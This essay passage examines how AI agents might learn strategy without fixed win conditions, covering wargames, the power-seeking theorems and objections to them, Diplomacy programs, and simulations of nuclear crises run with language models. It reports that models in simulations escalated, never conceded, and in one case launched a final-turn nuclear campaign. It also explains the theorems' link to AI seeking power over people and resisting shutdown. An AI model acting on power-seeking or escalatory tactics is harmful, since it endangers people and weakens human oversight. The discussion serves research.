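Military wargames are a practical example of disputed and changing aims. *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020), a study for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, compares them with the games that AI researchers commonly use. In a wargame, the two sides may have different objectives, and each may want to achieve a result while limiting casualties and expense. Designers often convert these aims into victory points. A program may behave implausibly if they get the balance wrong. The points can also steer it towards strategies the designers already had in mind.

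Objectives can also change during a game. A player trying to capture an important position may receive orders to fall back and reinforce another front. None of the benchmarks in the comparison, which included chess, StarCraft II and the team game Dota 2, varied its objectives in this way. Goodman and colleagues expected that transferring what an agent had learned under one objective to another would remain difficult for some time, but thought it would be less difficult if the objectives varied during training. Experiments with goal-conditioned agents have largely confirmed this.

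Self-play is harder to use when the two sides have different aims. If a government wants to end an insurgency and the insurgents only want to survive, a policy that works for the government is a poor model of what the insurgents will do. Designers can still train one agent to play many roles, as DeepMind did in XLand's competitive games, but they have to specify each side's aims.

Wargames with human players are also usually run only a few times, according to Goodman and colleagues, so rare events can distort the results or never appear. If a well-hidden tank column is spotted early in 5% of games, there is an 86% chance that three games will include no early sighting, while 1,000 automated games would include about 50. Each of DeepMind's StarCraft agents had up to 200 years of playing time to encounter rare events.

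Nobody can replay a real war, and the verdict on it may come decades later or never. Having few trials is a separate problem from having no win condition, as it is for the football manager who can't simulate a match. A good simulator would solve the shortage of trials, but its designers would need to know how armies, voters and allies respond to events.

### Advantages that serve many ends

Information, supplies, allies and freedom of action are useful for almost any war aim, so an agent might learn to acquire them before anyone has decided the war's aim. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of this idea for Markov decision processes. The paper was motivated by the question of whether AI systems would tend to seek power over people, but its theorems are also relevant to what an agent can learn without a fixed aim.

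They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals from there. If V\*(s) is the best return the agent can get from state s under a reward function R, then

Power(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] · E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

E is the average over the possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being in s, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

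Suppose an army has two choices, and only the final result matters:

- Fall back to a port, from which it can only evacuate.
- Take a road junction, from which it can either relieve a besieged town or cut the enemy's supply line.

The government has not yet decided how it ranks the three results. Each result comes first in two of the six possible rankings, so taking the junction is right for four rankings and falling back to the port is right for two. If the value of each result is drawn at random between 0 and 1, the port has a power of ½ and the junction has a power of ⅔, which is the average value of the better of two results.

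The general proof works by swapping rewards. If a ranking puts evacuation first, swapping evacuation with relieving the town gives a ranking that favours the junction. Every ranking that favours the port can be paired in this way with its own ranking that favours the junction, so the junction is right for at least as many rankings as the port.

Turner and colleagues proved that this holds whenever the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another, and the agent can reach those options only through the two actions. A related theorem covers agents that maximise their long-run average reward. They illustrate it with Pac-Man, keeping the rules of movement but replacing the score with other rewards. Under most of those rewards, avoiding immediate death is still better, because a living player can reach many more final states. Avoiding death is therefore close to a skill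 that remains useful without the win condition.

The theorems assume a finite number of states and an agent that sees the whole state and acts optimally. They also count every rearrangement of the rewards equally. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the assumption that the agent acts optimally. Its results require only that changing the agent's goal can redirect its choice in a suitable way, so they do not cover, for example, an agent that always goes to the port.

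### Objections to the power argument

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that power helps to achieve many goals from the claim that AI agents would seek enough of it to disempower humanity. He argues that the theorems don't establish the second claim. This objection matters little here, because an agent could learn useful strategic skills even if only the first claim were true.

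His objection to counting options is more serious. He imagines replacing the state in which an agent is shut down with a large network of harmless states, where the agent can do nothing but count sheep. The theorems would then imply that most reward functions favour entering that network. The same problem arises if the army's planners list evacuation on each of ten ships as a separate result, even though nobody cares which ship the army takes. Ten of the twelve results are then reached through the port, so falling back is right for five rankings in six.

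Thorstad points out that we give up the counting argument if we reply that a sensible agent would value all ten evacuations about equally. He also objects that an agent acts on its own values, so what it would do under rearranged values is little evidence of how it will behave. For a learner, the designers' choice of training goals has the same effect as the list of ships. An agent trained mainly on goals that need a port will learn to value ports.

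An action that leads to more options is not always better. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one move leads to a power of ¾ and another to ⅔, yet the first is optimal for only a third of goals. An army could face similar odds if a central depot gave access to three positions but a shorter road led directly to two of them. Going through the depot would be a detour unless the army wanted the third position.

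Advantages can also be impossible to compare. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) uses decision trees and randomly chosen goals to defend the idea that power serves many goals, but he proves that no measure of power based on this idea can rank every pair of options. A government that can either win an ally or capture an oilfield may gain different possibilities from each, so it can't tell which is better until it knows what it wants. Tarsney thinks the idea predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which few governments at war have.

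Opponents create a further difficulty because the theorems treat everyone else as part of a fixed environment. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) recalls the strategist Thomas Schelling's argument that the credibility of a threat depends partly on a state's ability to limit its own future options. An army that destroys the bridge behind it has fewer choices, but its enemy has more reason to believe it will stand and fight.

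A trained agent may not pursue its reward at all, as when the CoinRun agents ran past the coin. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an introductory post on the theorems, now includes a warning from its author that it may mislead readers who haven't understood this point.

The argument from power therefore best supports the view that skills transfer partially from one aim to another. Reading a map, protecting supplies and noticing when an ally is wavering should help with most aims, but deciding which advantage to give up for another often requires knowing the aim.

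### Human strategists

People have no fixed win condition for war either. Goldfarb and Lindsay cite a large literature in political psychology on the obstacles to clear judgement, and add that strained alliances make agreement even harder. Yet governments consider some commanders and diplomats better than others. Armed forces prepare for operations partly through wargames with assigned objectives, and presumably expect some of the skill to carry over to wars with unclear objectives.

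This is evidence that strategic skill doesn't require a fixed win condition, but it is weaker evidence about learning from reward, because people also learn from teachers, books and a lifetime of dealing with others. Their skill is hard to measure for the same reasons as a program's. A commander with no special ability has one chance in eight of winning three evenly matched battles in a row, and historians may later disagree about whether those victories served any purpose.

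### Learning to play Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy includes alliances and betrayal but has an exact win condition. Seven players each control a European power in the years before the First World War. They negotiate, often in private, then reveal their orders at the same time, and they are free to break their promises. A player wins by controlling 18 of the 34 supply centres.

Meta's program Cicero reached human-level play in Diplomacy in 2022. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes it as combining a 2.7-billion-parameter language model with strategic planning algorithms, with extensive training on records of human play. The planner looked for moves that would improve Cicero's expected score, but penalised moves that people were unlikely to make. A program that learned only by playing itself might adopt conventions its human allies would not understand.

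Cicero had a fixed score, but its designers also needed a model of how people play, which would be just as useful in a contest without a score. A later analysis, which Duffy and colleagues cite, attributed Cicero's success mainly to better strategy and less to its messages.

*DipLLM* (2025) also trains a language model to play Diplomacy, in the version without messages. The paper compares the model with Cicero and other programs by having one agent play against six copies of another. The objective again comes from the game and stays the same throughout.

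Duffy and colleagues instead tested general-purpose language models with no special training. Each model played France in 20 games, against six copies of a small model, and could send messages before every round of moves. The score was the sum of

- the last year in which the model was still in the game, up to a limit of 1925
- the number of supply centres it held at that point
- for a winner, the number of years remaining before 1925.

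Larger models generally scored higher, but instructions also had a large effect. One small model won three games out of ten before the experimenters forcefully told it to attack instead of holding its positions, and nine out of ten afterward. Its weights had not changed, so a poor result from a prompted model may reflect its instructions rather than the limits of its ability.

Other players' attitudes to a model usually worsened as its army grew, but OpenAI's o3 kept good relations despite a large army. It scored 3.1 points more than Kimi-K2, another strong model, when players could not send messages, but only 0.65 points more when they could, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's friendships made it reluctant to take territory from its allies. Such reluctance lowers a player's score, but a real government would still need those allies after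 the point where the game ends.

Researchers can also study negotiation without relying on the game's outcome. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) classifies the tactics in players' messages, such as sharing plans for a move, to see how much language models differ from human players. However, a model could resemble people closely and still negotiate badly.

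### Simulated crises

In Payne's experiment, language models played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The three models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, have since been replaced by newer ones. They played 21 games, and each model faced a copy of itself in one of them. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

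Payne set the aims in advance through seven scenarios, such as a contest over resources or a threat to a regime's survival. A balance of territory determined the winner. A side won outright if the balance reached five points in its favour, and otherwise the side that was ahead at the end won. The table shows wins and losses against other models:

| Model | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
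| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

In games with no stated deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every time. With a deadline, it became much more aggressive and won most of its games. There were few games, and Payne notes that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other differences between scenarios may have contributed. Still, the models' ranking depended heavily on whether the game had a stated deadline, which a single rating of strategic skill would not have shown.

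Goodman and colleagues describe a similar problem with human players, who may gamble everything on the last turn of a wargame because nothing comes after it. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign on the final turn, which a rule simulating accidents turned into all-out nuclear war, and GPT-5.2 won. A fixed win condition can therefore teach or reward behaviour that would be disastrous if the world continued after the game.

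The models never chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when they were losing. Payne suggests that their training may discourage giving in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The scoring may also explain this. The side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory, so a leader who gave up land to secure peace would only have moved closer to defeat.

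Other simulations do not name a winner. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which language models acted for different countries during a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to starting a war. The experimenters measured how far the crisis escalated. All the models escalated at first, with no predictable pattern. Escalation is easier to score than success, but a low score is not always good, because a country that surrenders at once also avoids escalation.

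Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) accept in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that their questions have no correct answers. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear crises, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model advised and adding sentences that raised the stakes. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order.

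In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. All five answers to a prompt agreed only 43% of the time. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, but the benchmark can't show whether this is bias or a sensible response to that country's position.

Consistency is a useful minimum standard when nobody knows the right answer. An adviser who recommends first a threat and then restraint, with no new information, is probably not following a considered strategy. But a model could pass this test by giving the same bad advice every time. The benchmark also has no live opponent, so it doesn't test whether a model can follow a plan through or respond when the plan fails.

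The next table compares these experiments:

| Experiment | Who set the aims? | Did they change during play? | Measure of success | Trained for the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero | Rules of the game | No | Game score | Yes |
| DipLLM | Rules of the game | No | Game score | Yes |
| Duffy and colleagues | Rules and instructions | No | Years, supply centres and early wins | No |
| Payne | Experimenter's scenarios | No | Balance of territory | No |
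| 14-day crisis | Experimenters | No | None; escalation measured | No |
| Jensen and colleagues | Experts' scenarios | Single decisions only | None; choices and consistency measured | No |

The two systems trained for their task each had a fixed game score. The experiments without a winner used models that had not been trained for the task, so these experiments show how existing models behave, but not whether reward could have taught those models to do better.

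### A game that never ends

DeepMind's work with EVE Online may eventually provide better evidence, because the game has thousands of competing players and no final victory. A group of players can count its ships and star systems, but its members decide for themselves whether they want wealth, security or revenge.

Moufarek and Bolton list four abilities that the programme will test: learning new skills without losing old ones, remembering events over long periods, planning weeks or years ahead, and dealing with many other players at once. Research will begin in an offline copy of the game, then move to EVE Frontier, a related game in which the rules of the world can change. DeepMind will consider bringing agents into the main game only when their abilities are mature.

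The August announcement includes no results for these agents. The partnership has so far produced a help system that uses Gemini to answer new players' questions, which provides no evidence about strategic play. The early stages may also leave out part of what makes EVE Online relevant, because an offline copy can reproduce ships and markets, but the alliances and grudges come from the players. If DeepMind fills the copy with agents that have simple, fixed goals, it will test long-term planning but not how agents handle disputed aims.

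### An experiment that combines the difficulties

None of these experiments combines capable opponents, aims that change during play and success that no exact formula can score. An experiment that did could take a game like Diplomacy, remove the rule for winning and add trade, domestic politics and binding treaties. The simulator would record what happened but give no points.

Each state would answer to a council of people who began with different priorities. They would read reports of events, argue and revise their instructions every few turns. In half of the games the council would announce its new aims, and in the rest the agent would have to infer them from the council's reactions. The reports would come from an independent source, so that an agent couldn't make its task easier by controlling what the council knew.

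The experimenters would train four agents in the same simulator, with the same network and the same amount of computing:

| | Exact score | Judgements from councils |
|---|---|---|
| Aims stay fixed | Agent A | Agent B |
| Aims change during play | Agent C | Agent D |

For A and C, the designers would write a formula for every aim. B and D would learn from a reward model trained on the councils' comparisons of earlier games, and the councils would add new comparisons as play improved. A language model without further training would provide a baseline, since pretraining might already have given it a good deal of knowledge about strategy.

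All five would then play under new councils with changing aims and no scoring formula. Their opponents would include skilled people and programs that none of the five had met in training, and some would adapt from one game to the next. Judges who had taken no part in the training would read the records of two games with the same starting position and council. Without knowing which agent had played which game, they would choose the agent that had served the council better. The experimenters would report the judges' disagreements as well as the majority verdict, because the verdict alone could hide a split.

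Testing on this scale would be practical. About 200 comparisons are enough to distinguish an agent that judges prefer 60% of the time from one they prefer half the time. If three judges each spent an hour on every comparison, the test would take 600 hours of work. To check for late consequences, the simulator could continue each game for another twenty simulated years, with the same simple program controlling every state, and a second group of judges could then give its verdict.

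If D clearly outperformed the untrained model and did at least as well as A, the model would have learned strategic skill from reward without a fixed win condition. If C succeeded but D failed, the likely cause would be the councils' judgements as a source of reward, not the changing aims. If B succeeded but C and D failed, the changing aims would be the more likely cause. If even A did badly with a fixed aim and an exact score, the experiment would provide little evidence about win conditions, because the simulator or the opponents might be too difficult for the method.
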